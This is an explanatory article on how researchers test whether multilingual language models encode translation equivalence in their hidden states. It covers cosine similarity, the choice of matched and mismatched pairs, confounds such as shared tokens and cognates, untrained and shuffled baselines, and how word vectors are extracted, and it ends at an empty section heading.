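# Testing whether multilingual language models represent translation equivalence

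## What translation equivalence is and what hidden layers contain

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages. At each of its layers, it computes new vectors, which are long lists of numbers, for the words of a text. Translation equivalence is the relation between words or sentences in different languages that can stand for each other in a given use, such as English "dog" and Spanish "perro". Researchers test whether a model's vectors encode this relation by comparing the vectors of translations with those of unrelated items. The answer matters mostly for languages with little written text, such as Swahili, because what a model learned from English may carry over to them if it represents words and their translations as the same concept.

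### Equivalence comes in degrees

Single words in different languages rarely match completely in meaning. In his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, the linguist Jakobson compared English "cheese" with its standard Russian counterpart, "syr". Cottage cheese is a cheese but not "syr", so Russians ask for "cheese and cottage cheese" as two things. He thought whole messages could still match when the words did not, because a speaker can always add words to supply the missing meaning.

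Most words also have more than one good translation. In *Chinese translation norms for 1,429 English words*, Wen and van Heuven (2016) asked 28 Chinese-English bilinguals to type the first Chinese translation that came to mind for each word. About 71 percent of the words drew more than one correct answer. The lexicons used in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) list on average 7.7 equivalents per word for French, 12.9 for Russian and exactly 1 for Chinese. Given the bilinguals' answers, the Chinese figure seems to reflect the dictionary rather than the language. Scoring a model against a single listed answer can therefore count correct translations as errors.

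Some of the variety comes from words with several senses. English "bark" can mean a dog's noise or the outer layer of a tree. Spanish uses "ladrido" for the first and "corteza" for the second, so "bark" and "corteza" are equivalent in a sentence about oaks but not in one about dogs. Another language may also have two words for what English speakers consider one meaning. For "fish", Spanish uses "pez" for the animal and "pescado" for the food, while French uses "poisson" for both, as a translation graph in *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions* shows.

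False friends are words that are spelled the same in two languages but have different meanings. For example, French "coin" means corner, and Dutch "brand" means fire. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) had EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages, translate French words into English. It wrongly copied "coin" unchanged. But their automatic scoring also marked "woman", a correct translation of "femme", as wrong because the word list expected "wife".

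Grammatical words are harder to pair. Dryer's *Definite Articles* classified 620 languages and found 198 with neither a definite nor an indefinite article, so English "the" has no corresponding word in those languages. Whole sentences can also differ in what they specify. Jakobson noted that to translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. The Russian sentence leaves open whether it was "a worker" or "the worker".

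Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured such differences for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear around it in Wikipedia. For "beautiful", they took the nearest English neighbours ("colourful", "love", "delicate"), translated those into French, and checked whether French "beau" was equally close to the translations. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions. Number words, kinship terms and words for time scored between 0.49 and 0.84, while "dog" scored 0.37 and "feather" 0.12. These values look low partly because the method is noisy. Two bodies of English text compared in the same way averaged only 0.53. The scores for 201 Dutch-English word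 pairs correlated at 0.33 with bilinguals' ratings, and at 0.60 after averaging by subject area. The ranking of subject areas is therefore more reliable than the score of any one word.

Human raters judge the degree of equivalence between sentences. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) introduced a five-point scale for this called XSTS. A bilingual rater compares two sentences without being told which is the original, and judges only how closely their meanings match. A score of 4 out of 5 requires the same meaning and allows differences only in style, emphasis and connotation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the translation model NLLB-200, used the scale and had all raters score a common set of pairs to adjust for differences in strictness. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses a newer version in which raters also compare register. Most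 tests of hidden states label pairs only as matched or mismatched.

### From a word to its hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one such as "balustrade" may be several subword tokens. The model then looks up an input embedding for each token, a vector whose values it learned in training. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) examined the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. At this stage, "bark" has the same embedding in "The bark of the oak" as in a text about dogs. French "coin" and English "coin" also share an embedding if the two languages share the token.

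The layers change that. In each layer, attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A layer's output vector for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. The encoder of this NLLB-200 has 12 layers, so "bark" gets 12 hidden states, and at some layer the presence of "oak" can shift the vector for "bark" towards its tree-related meaning. A model that generates text converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

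A hidden state therefore contains information about meaning, grammar, context, the language of the text and more. Mathewson estimated how much meaning and language each contribute in NLLB-200, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and feeding in each word on its own. The concept a word expressed accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance among the vectors, and its language accounted for 25.7 percent. The rest was specific to the combination of word and language.

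In a transformer encoder, attention lets each token's vector draw on the whole text. In a decoder, which produces text one token at a time, the vector draws only on the token itself and the tokens before it. For example, a decoder's hidden states for "bark" are the same at every layer in "The bark was loud" and "The bark was rough", because only "The" comes before it. The sense can become clear only in the vectors of later tokens, whereas an encoder can distinguish the two senses at "bark" itself.

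Word order creates a related difficulty between languages. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, pair "I ate the apple" with "Ich habe den Apfel gegessen", matching "ate" with "gegessen" and leaving "habe" unmatched. In a decoder, a word's vector depends only on that word and those before it, so only the German verb's vector can include information about the apple. The two vectors would therefore differ even if the model treated the verbs as perfect equivalents.

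Anyone who wants to read hidden states needs access to the model's weights, and the same few open models recur in this research:

- Multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder that learned to fill in masked words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages.
- NLLB-200, from Meta, translates among 200 languages; its encoder processes the source sentence and its decoder produces the translation.
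- Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a family of general-purpose decoders that learned mostly from English text.
- EuroLLM is a decoder. Körner and colleagues studied its 1.7-billion-parameter version at 26 points during training.
- Small bilingual models, trained for experiments, let researchers control what a model learns from. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, for example, set the amount of text in each language and the order in which the languages arrived.

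### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two hidden states $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator cancels the effect of their lengths, so the cosine depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

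A raw cosine similarity means little by itself because a model's vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. If "dog" and "perro" have a cosine of 0.9, that value should be compared with the cosine of "dog" and an unrelated word such as "mesa" (table). *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024), a survey of the field, recommends normalising by the average similarity in the space, and stronger corrections exist.

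Spelling can raise the cosine as well. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained four small Dutch-English decoders that differed in which identically spelled words shared an input embedding. They averaged each word's hidden states separately over 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences and compared the two averages. With a shared embedding, the averages were similar both for words like "brand", which means different things in the two languages, and for words like "winter", which means the same in both. With separate embeddings, the similarity was lower for both kinds of word. A high cosine between two words with the same spelling is therefore poor evidence of shared meaning, although these models trained on only about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch, and a larger model may separate the meanings better.

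### Three claims about equivalence

"The model captures translation equivalence" can mean any of three claims:

1. Translations lie closer together than non-translations.
2. The vectors are enough to pick a translation out of many candidates, either directly or after a fitted transformation.
3. The model uses the shared content to produce its output.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

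Claim (1) is about averages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) used a typical test, which subtracts the average cosine similarity of non-parallel sentence pairs from that of parallel pairs at each layer. The difference was positive, most clearly in the middle layers.

An average gap can coexist with many individual failures. Suppose "dog" has a cosine of 0.82 with "perro", 0.84 with "gato" (cat) and about 0.6 with everything else. The translation is far above the average non-translation, so claim (1) holds, and yet a search for the nearest Spanish word returns "gato". *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) describes models with this weakness, in which translations lie close together but so do unrelated items. Claim (2) needs the translation to beat every rival. For an item $\mathbf{u}_i$ with translation $\mathbf{v}_i$, and $s$ a similarity such as the cosine,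 the condition is

$$s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_i) > \max_{j\neq i} s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

and the score is the share of items that meet it. Cao and colleagues put multilingual BERT through a demanding version, in which the search had to find the right word in the right sentence among 1,024 test sentences. It succeeded for 24.1 percent of words, averaged over five European languages paired with English. After a fitted rotation of the vectors it succeeded for 30.0 percent. Both figures are far above chance, and both leave most words without their translation.

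The candidates here come only from the other language. A stricter condition, called strong alignment, also includes candidates from the item's own language. In the example from *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022), "fast" may be the nearest English word to "rapide" while the French word "lent" (slow) is even nearer, so the pair meets the ordinary condition but not the strict one. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that no model could fully meet the strict condition without losing useful information about context and language.

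How well grammatical words appear to match across languages can depend heavily on the measure. In NLLB-200, Mathewson found that pronouns and pointing words had the lowest average similarity across languages, at 0.45, compared with 0.77 for nouns for people. But in multilingual BERT, Cao and colleagues retrieved the right translation for 70 percent of pronouns and 61 percent of nouns. The two studies used different models and very different sets of languages, so the comparison is loose. Cao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their result. One noun can replace another in most sentences, so nouns have many close alternatives, while grammatical words cannot replace one another. A word with few close alternatives is easy to retrieve even when its similarity to its translation is modest.

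Claim (3) is about causes. Recovering "perro" from the hidden state of "dog" shows that the information is there, but the later layers may not use it. To find out, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes, as *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) and Körner and colleagues do with activation patching. A low cosine similarity does not refute claim (3), because it compares whole vectors. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that a component trained on top of the model can rely on a small part of the vector, where the two languages may agree well.

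Translations can become easier to match in a model's hidden layers without the model performing better. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) notes that vector-based scores often correlate only loosely with results on practical tasks. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested the link by training 39 models on one or two languages each and varying only the tokenizer. Tokenizers that gave the second language more vocabulary made its sentences much easier to match with their translations in the early and middle layers. Disabling the neurons behind a fact in one language also did more damage to the same fact in the other, which suggests that the two languages shared more of the model's internal mechanisms. Yet the gain or loss from training on a second language stayed essentially the same.

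## Choosing matched pairs, mismatched pairs and baseline models

A test's result depends on both the matched pairs chosen, such as "dog" and "perro", and the mismatched pairs, such as "dog" and "mesa". If the matched pairs share names, spelling or length and the mismatched pairs do not, a model can pass the test without representing meaning. Running the same test on a baseline model, such as an untrained copy, helps show how much of the score comes from these features.

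### Sources of matched pairs

Bilingual dictionaries supply the most words. Much research on word translation uses MUSE, which *Comparable Corpora* (2025) describes as a collection of dictionaries for 110 language pairs, each split into training and test words. Software compiled the entries, and nobody corrected them by hand. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) asked fluent speakers of five languages to label the words and found that about a quarter were proper nouns. Names identify a person or place but have no meaning to translate, and they produced erratic scores. One method correctly matched 89 percent of 279 names between English and German, but only 51 percent of the same names between English and Danish.

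The dictionaries also omit many valid translations, especially inflected forms. From English to Bulgarian, one method seemed to beat another by 6.7 percentage points, but the lead shrank to 0.1 points when Kementchedjhieva and her co-authors checked the answers by hand and accepted valid translations that the dictionary lacked. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) found that in the dictionaries for four Romance languages, about 20 percent of the test words are forms of a word that also appears in the training list. This makes the test easier for a map fitted on the training words than the split suggests.

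The Swadesh list is much shorter but covers far more languages. The linguist Morris Swadesh compiled it from basic concepts, such as body parts, family members and natural phenomena, because languages seldom borrow words for these. The 101 basic concepts in Mathewson's study come from it. But the list's words are unusually easy. In NLLB-200, the list's concrete nouns had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 across languages, compared with 0.78 for other concrete nouns such as "hammer" and "basket". The tokenizer split the Swadesh nouns into fewer tokens (an average of 1.73 per word, compared with 2.21), and this difference statistically accounted for all of their higher similarity. A good score on the Swadesh list may therefore not carry over to longer words.

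*Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) provides a dataset that suits graded comparisons. It contains 1,888 pairs of English words, such as "wood" and "timber", with translations of each pair into 11 other languages. In every language, at least ten native speakers rated the similarity of the two words in each pair from 0 to 6. Each entry therefore supplies two matched pairs ("wood" and "timber", each with its translation) and mismatched pairs whose words have a known degree of similarity.

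Some of its translations are compromises. The translators had to translate the two words in a pair differently, so because Estonian "puit" covers both "wood" and "timber", they used a compound meaning "wood material" for "timber". Mandarin has no general word for "brother", so they had to choose between the words for an older and a younger brother. When a second translator worked independently on 100 of the pairs, the two translators agreed on 84.8 percent of words on average, from 78 percent in French to 99 percent in Hebrew. Keeping only the words on which two translators agree is an easy way to clean any word list.

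The usual source of sentence pairs is FLORES+. Its English sentences come from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's sites, and professional translators translated them into more than 200 languages. Because all versions share the same original, a researcher can pair any two languages. The quality of the translations varies, however. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker per language check the first 50 sentences in four languages. The checkers judged 34 sentences correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. Many of the faults were only misspellings, but 13 of the Jinghpaw sentences had errors that made them unusable. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, people are told to organise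 the houses that blocked the way. This pair should have a low similarity score, so a low overall score for Jinghpaw may reflect the test set more than the model.

A model may also have seen the test sentences in training. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) notes that Bloomz, a multilingual decoder, was trained on FLORES, while Llama 3.1 has no reported training on it. High similarity in Bloomz could therefore come partly from memorised pairs. Testing on newly translated sentences helps check for this.

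### Kinds of mismatched pair

The right partner for "dog" depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to exclude.

| Mismatched partner for "dog" | Example | What it rules out if "perro" is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Random word from the other language | "mesa" (table) | All the model's vectors are similar |
| Word with the same part of speech and similar length and frequency | "libro" (book) | The vectors match only on these features |
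| Word with a related meaning | "gato" (cat) | The vectors encode only the general topic |
| Different word from the same language | "table" | The vectors cluster mainly by language |

The usual way to make random pairs is to shuffle one side of the list. *Improving Lexical Difficulty Prediction with Context-Aligned Contrastive Learning and Ridge Ensembling* (2026) does this with a random permutation $\pi$ and compares

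$$s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_i)\quad\text{with}\quad s(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_{\pi(i)})$$

for every item $i$. A random permutation leaves one item in its original place on average, however long the list is, so the code should exclude cases where $\pi(i)=i$. It should also exclude synonyms. If the list contains both "car" and "automobile", a shuffle can pair "car" with a correct translation.

Random partners make a weak test because they differ from the true translation in many ways. "Perro" is a common noun, while a random partner might be a rare adverb that the tokenizer splits into four pieces. Shuffling partners only among words with the same part of speech, the same number of tokens and a similar frequency controls for these differences.

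Mismatched pairs are a harder test when the partners are related. Vulić and colleagues distinguish similarity, as between "graffiti" and "frescos", from association, as between "painter" and "frescos". Vectors learned from text tend to mix the two because both kinds of pair occur in the same contexts. Even opposites such as "sober" and "drunk" can have similar vectors. A model might place "dog" near "perro" only because both occur in texts about pets, and "gato" would then be about as close. Researchers can use the ratings in Multi-SimLex to check whether the model's similarity scores for mismatched pairs rise and fall with human judgements. For sentences, a related partner can be the correct translation with one fact changed, such as a date or who did what to whom.

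A related word may be an acceptable translation in one language but not in another. Many languages, for example, use one word for "bark" and "skin". In NLLB-200, Mathewson found an average cosine similarity of 0.37 between concepts that share a word in languages from at least three families, and 0.29 between concepts that share a word in no language in the reference database. A speaker of the language should therefore check related words before counting them as mismatched pairs.

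Mismatched pairs within one language test for strong alignment, a stricter condition that requires an item's translation to be closer to it than other texts in its own language are. A model fails this test if its vectors cluster mainly by language. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) measures strong alignment by dividing the average similarity of translations by the average similarity of different items within one language. A ratio above 1 means that translations are closer, on average, than unrelated texts in the same language. Strong anisotropy pushes the ratio towards 1 because it raises both averages. With averages of 0.97 and 0.95, for example, the ratio is only 1.02.

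This comparison is demanding. In the search benchmark *LAReQA* (2020), each question has a correct answer in each of 11 languages, and all the answers are in one pool. *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) reports that models trained on questions and answers in the same language were strongly biased toward answers in the question's language. Training on machine-translated, mixed-language examples reduced this bias, but the resulting model was worse at searching within a single language. A model that fails against same-language partners may still represent equivalence, so researchers should report results with those partners separately.

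### Confounds in the items

**Shared tokens.** Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small decoders, each on English and one of six other languages, and varied which tokens the two languages shared. They took 500 tokens that mean similar things in both languages and 500 that mean different things. For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between its average hidden state in English text and its average in the other language. The similarity should be higher for tokens with similar meanings, and in most models it was. The effect size was between 1.3 and 5.1 when the languages shared all such tokens or only those with similar meanings, and between 0.5 and 1.0 when they shared none.

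When the languages shared only the tokens with different meanings, the result reversed in Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. These tokens had higher cosine similarities than the true equivalents, with effect sizes between −1.6 and −1.0. Spanish and German showed no significant difference. Sharing a token can therefore increase similarity more than sharing a meaning does, especially in languages distant from English. Kallini and colleagues used another model, XLM-R, to sort the tokens by meaning, so some may be in the wrong group, but sorting errors are unlikely to produce reversals this large.

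Without shared tokens, a model can also fail to align perfect equivalents. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained decoders on two copies of English with separate vocabularies, so that every token had an exact counterpart in the other copy. The embeddings of counterparts had an average cosine of 0.02 when each copy made up half of the text, and 0.28 when one copy made up 90 percent. Because the two copies were identical in meaning and grammar, poor translations cannot explain these low values.

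Names, digits and punctuation often pass through translation unchanged. An English sentence and its Spanish translation may both contain "Obama" and "2019", while a random Spanish sentence will usually contain neither. Taguchi and colleagues found that FLORES+ has many names, and that copying only the names from the English source scored above zero on a standard translation metric. In hidden-state tests, a gap between matched and mismatched pairs in an untrained model is a sign of this overlap. Researchers can drop the affected pairs or choose mismatched partners that contain the same names and numbers.

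Cognates are words with a related form and meaning, such as English "answer" and Dutch "antwoord". Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, examined 5,285 English-Dutch cognates in a small bilingual model. Their spelling similarity correlated at 0.75 with the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The embeddings of "material" and "materiaal" were very close, and those of "answer" and "antwoord" were much less so, although both pairs are good translations.

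Loanwords have a similar effect. In NLLB-200, Mathewson found an average cosine of 0.89 for international words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet", against 0.80 for the Swadesh list. Within the Swadesh list, spelling explained only about 1 percent of the differences between concepts, probably because so few of its words look alike across languages. Plotting cosine similarity against spelling similarity shows whether an item set has this problem. If the advantage of matched pairs disappears among words with dissimilar spellings, the advantage came from the words' form.

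Škrjanec and colleagues tested whether words that exist in both Dutch and English were easier for their four Dutch-English models to predict. They took sentences from reading experiments with bilinguals, in which a shared word and a control word follow the same opening. For example, "The residents dislike the" continues with either "winter", which is also a Dutch word, or "prison", which has the same length and a similar frequency in English. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word, so lower surprisal means that the word is easier to predict.

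When the two languages shared an embedding for a word, both cognates such as "winter" and false friends such as "brand" had lower surprisal than their controls. The result for false friends is surprising because sharing an embedding with an unrelated meaning might be expected to make a word harder to predict. When the languages had separate embeddings, neither kind of word had significantly lower surprisal than its controls. Bilingual readers read cognates faster than controls but showed no significant difference for false friends. Only the model that shared embeddings for cognates but not for false friends reproduced this pattern.

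Frequency largely explained the models' advantage on cognates and false friends over control words. A shared embedding is trained on text in both languages, while a control word's embedding is trained on text in only one. Škrjanec and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted surprisal from word type. Adding English frequency for cognates, and the frequencies in both languages for false friends, more than halved each estimated advantage and left neither statistically significant.

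The regressions cannot completely separate frequency from word type. The two were strongly correlated because control words do not occur in the other language, and the test had only 22 sentence pairs for cognates and 32 for false friends. Even so, researchers should match words with shared spellings to controls on their total count in both languages. If they match on frequency in only one language, as most psycholinguistic lists do, the model will have seen the shared words more often in training.

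Words with several senses usually lower a good model's score. In Mathewson's data, "bark", "lie" and "fly" were among the concepts with low similarity across languages, probably because of their second senses in English. A low score doesn't prove that second senses are the cause, since "louse" scored lowest of all (0.12) and is rare in web text. One filter is to translate each word into the other language and back, and keep it only if the original word returns as the main translation. This also removes many dictionary errors.

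Translations keep traces of the language they came from. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained models on text translated from one language and tested them on text translated from another. The models predicted the test text better when the two source languages had similar syntax. The correlation between syntactic similarity and the models' error was modest, about −0.25.

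All the non-English text in FLORES+ was translated from English, so it may follow the original's clause order and punctuation more closely than independently written text would. Shuffling the pairs does not remove this confound, because a shuffled partner follows the structure of a different English sentence. A better check uses sentences originally written in the other language, or a second, freer translation. If the similarity drops sharply, it depended partly on sentence structure. The style of the translations can matter too. Taguchi and colleagues noted that the Japanese side of FLORES+ uses the polite register throughout, although Japanese normally uses a neutral register for the kinds of written text it was translated from.

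### Untrained and shuffled baselines

Removing every confound from the items is difficult, so researchers also run the same test where shared meaning cannot affect the result. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) compared sentences paired with their translations and sentences paired at random. XLM-R gave both kinds of pairs equally high, almost perfect cosine similarity, and a BERT model with random weights showed the same pattern.

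In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) used both baselines in a larger experiment to test whether parallel data (sentences together with their translations) helps a model develop shared representations. They trained four 24-layer decoders with 1.4 billion parameters, each on 200 billion tokens, about 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish. Parallel data made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the training text. To keep the topics comparable, they drew 5 percent of every model's text from the same parallel collections.

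They then averaged the hidden states of each sentence at every layer and computed the cosine similarity of 2,000 English-Finnish translation pairs from news text. For comparison, they paired each Finnish sentence with 50 random English sentences. In all four models, the similarity of translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply after layer 22. The similarity of random pairs followed the same pattern, which means that much of the rise came from all the vectors moving closer together. Without the random pairs, the rise could have seemed to show that the middle layers represent the meaning that the two languages share.

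Translations were still clearly more similar than random pairs, but the untrained model also showed a clear gap. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that the cause may be tokens that a sentence shares with its translation, such as names. For example, suppose an untrained model gives each token an independent random vector, and the researcher averages these vectors over a sentence. Two sentences of 20 different tokens each, with 4 tokens in common, then have an expected cosine of about 4/20, or 0.2, compared with about 0 for sentences with no tokens in common. The layers of a real untrained model mix the vectors further, but they do not necessarily remove the difference.

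Sentence length can also have a smaller effect on similarity scores. If all token vectors share a direction, the average over a long sentence lies closer to that direction than the average over a short one. Two long sentences are then more similar than a long and a short one. Translations tend to be closer in length than random pairs, so they score slightly higher even if the vectors don't represent their shared meaning.

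A second measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), gave clearer evidence of sharing. It finds combinations of the numbers in the two languages' vectors that rise and fall together. Over 20,000 translation pairs, the trained models reached about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above both the untrained model and the trained models with shuffled pairs. The amount of parallel data made no visible difference, even between 0 and 5 percent.

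Most of their other tests gave similar results. When they projected the hidden states onto two dimensions, the English and Finnish sentences overlapped in the middle layers of every model. Parallel data slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond mainly to one language, and it may have sped up sharing in the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps. The training data for the model with no parallel data may still have included some translations by accident, because web text often contains them. They conclude that the two languages share representations, and that cosine similarity was the only unreliable measure of the five they tried.

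The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why shuffled pairs matter when comparing two trained models. To study code-switched text, which mixes two languages within a sentence, they trained small decoders on 100 million tokens of English and Dutch or English and Chinese. For four variants of each model, they replaced about 10 percent of the words in the training text with translations. The variants differed in whether the replacement rate stayed constant or fell during training, and in whether any word could be replaced or only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

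Code-switching raised the cosine similarity of translated words more for English and Chinese than for English and Dutch. But the similarity of random English-Chinese word pairs, the baseline, rose too, so the increase for translated words was not enough to show success. Huang and her co-authors therefore also ran a retrieval test, in which the model had to find a sentence's translation among 1,000 candidates. The table gives the percentage of translations it found, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would find 0.1 percent.

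| Training text | English to Dutch | Dutch to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code-switching | 13.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Constant rate, any word | 30.5 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Falling rate, any word | 20.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Constant rate, selected word types | 21.5 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Falling rate, selected word types | 17.2 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

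Code-switching more than doubled retrieval between English and Dutch in the best variant, but roughly halved it between English and Chinese in every variant. The cosine similarity of English-Chinese translations rose even though the model became worse at telling them apart from other sentences. The Chinese models also became worse at judging which of two Chinese sentences is grammatical, with accuracy falling from 76 percent to about 55 percent, close to guessing. Huang and colleagues caution that the distance between the languages may not be the only cause. The rules of the competition they entered limited their training data, so they built their own dictionaries from film subtitles, and errors in these probably did more harm in Chinese.

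A credible test needs at least three baselines:

1. **Shuffled pairs.** The researcher keeps the same vectors and changes only the pairing, ideally 100 times or more. The spread of the results shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. This baseline exposes anisotropy, but shared names and spellings can still pass it, because shuffling separates them along with the meanings.
2. **An untrained copy of the model.** The copy has the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. The researcher runs the full test on it at every layer, with several sets of random weights. A gap in the copy comes from the items, the tokenizer or the way of averaging, and only the part of the trained model's gap that exceeds it can reflect learning.
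3. **A subset with no shared characters or tokens.** Training can strengthen the effect of shared tokens, as the reversed results of Kallini and colleagues show, so an untrained copy may underestimate it. For languages with the same script, the researcher should compare the tokens themselves, since two words that look different can still have a piece in common. For languages with different scripts, it is enough to remove digits, shared punctuation and names in the other script.

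The third baseline can also strengthen a positive result. Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. Shuffling the concept labels within each language gave a ratio of 1.01. With the correct labels, and after subtracting each language's average vector, the ratio was 2.46. The ratio was 2.60 among pairs of languages with entirely different scripts, so shared spelling cannot account for the result.

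## Turning a word or sentence into one vector

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but a word such as "balustrade" may have three or four hidden states in each layer, and a sentence may have thirty. Researchers must therefore choose what text to give the model, which tokens' hidden states to use and how to combine them. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) extracted vectors for English words from ten models in three ways. The extraction method changed their results about as much as the choice of model did.

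### The input text

The simplest input is the word alone. This requires only a dictionary, and there is no surrounding text to make two words' vectors similar. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained small encoders on English and a copy of English with different token numbers, then fed in each word between the markers that open and close a text. At layer 8, the nearest word in the other language was the correct one for 79 percent of 2,048 vocabulary items, compared with almost none in an untrained encoder.

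Bare words work less well in larger models and real languages. Models learn from running text, so a word on its own is an unusual input. Many tokenizers also give a word a different token at the start of a text than after a space, and the model may rarely have seen the first version. A bare word also doesn't indicate its language, so false friends such as French and English "coin" have a cosine of 1 at every layer.

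A carrier sentence gives every word the same context. Tikhomirova and Wulff used "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" In a decoder, only the part of the carrier before the word can affect the word's hidden state, so the word should come at or near the end. The researcher can keep the carrier in English, which places Spanish words in a foreign sentence, or translate it. A translated carrier should mention the word rather than use it, because using a noun can require an article such as "el" or "la", which would reveal the noun's gender.

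The drawback is that a carrier raises the similarity of every pair. Attention mixes information from the carrier into the word's vector, and this part is much the same for all words. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a word part of length 1 and a carrier part of length $L$, at right angles to each other, and the carrier part is the same in both languages. If the word parts of two items have cosine $c$, the full vectors have cosine

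$$\frac{c+L^2}{1+L^2}$$

With $L=2$, the cosine between two unrelated words rises from 0 to 0.8, and the cosine between two translations with $c=0.5$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 even though the word parts are unchanged. Subtracting each language's average vector, as Mathewson did with NLLB-200, removes this kind of constant part.

Averaging a word's hidden states over many natural sentences avoids dependence on any single context. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over 50 web sentences per word, then fitted linear probes to predict 58 properties of the words, such as how concrete people find them. They measured how much better each probe predicted the real values than shuffled ones. Compared with using the bare word, adding any context improved the median result by 0.112 (in units of explained variance), and all 58 properties improved. The 50-sentence average did better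 than the single carrier sentence. With bare words, results also peaked more sharply and in later layers. These findings support using context, but they concern meaning within English, so they don't show how much context helps in matching translations.

*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 ways of extracting word vectors from BERT encoders, using six languages and five tasks. One task was to find a word's translation after fitting a map between the vectors of two single-language encoders. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In one set-up, vectors for words encoded alone scored 0.486 for English and Finnish, and vectors averaged over ten sentences containing the word scored 0.503. Using 100 sentences instead of ten added little on any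 task. Context helped multilingual BERT considerably more than it helped the single-language encoders.

In these experiments, including the opening and closing markers in the average made the vectors worse for every language and model. Averaging over several lower layers worked better than using any single layer. For bare words, averaging the layers up to layer 6 scored 0.432 on translation, compared with 0.230 for the top six layers. On word similarity, measured by correlation with human ratings, the scores were 0.561 and 0.218. These layer results come mainly from single-language encoders with 12 layers, so they are a poor guide to where translations match best in a large multilingual decoder.

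Averaging also has drawbacks. An average for "bark" mixes its two senses in whatever proportion the corpus contains them. The source texts can also differ between languages. Vulić and colleagues took their English, German and Finnish sentences from the European Parliament and their Russian and Chinese ones from the United Nations, so some of the differences between language pairs may come from the documents. Averages are still the natural choice for comparing contextual models with older methods that give each word one fixed vector. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison by averaging over all of a word's contexts. The fixed vectors were better at retrieving translations when trained on 200,000 sentences per language, but BERT was far better when both were trained on a million.

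### Word pairs inside parallel sentences

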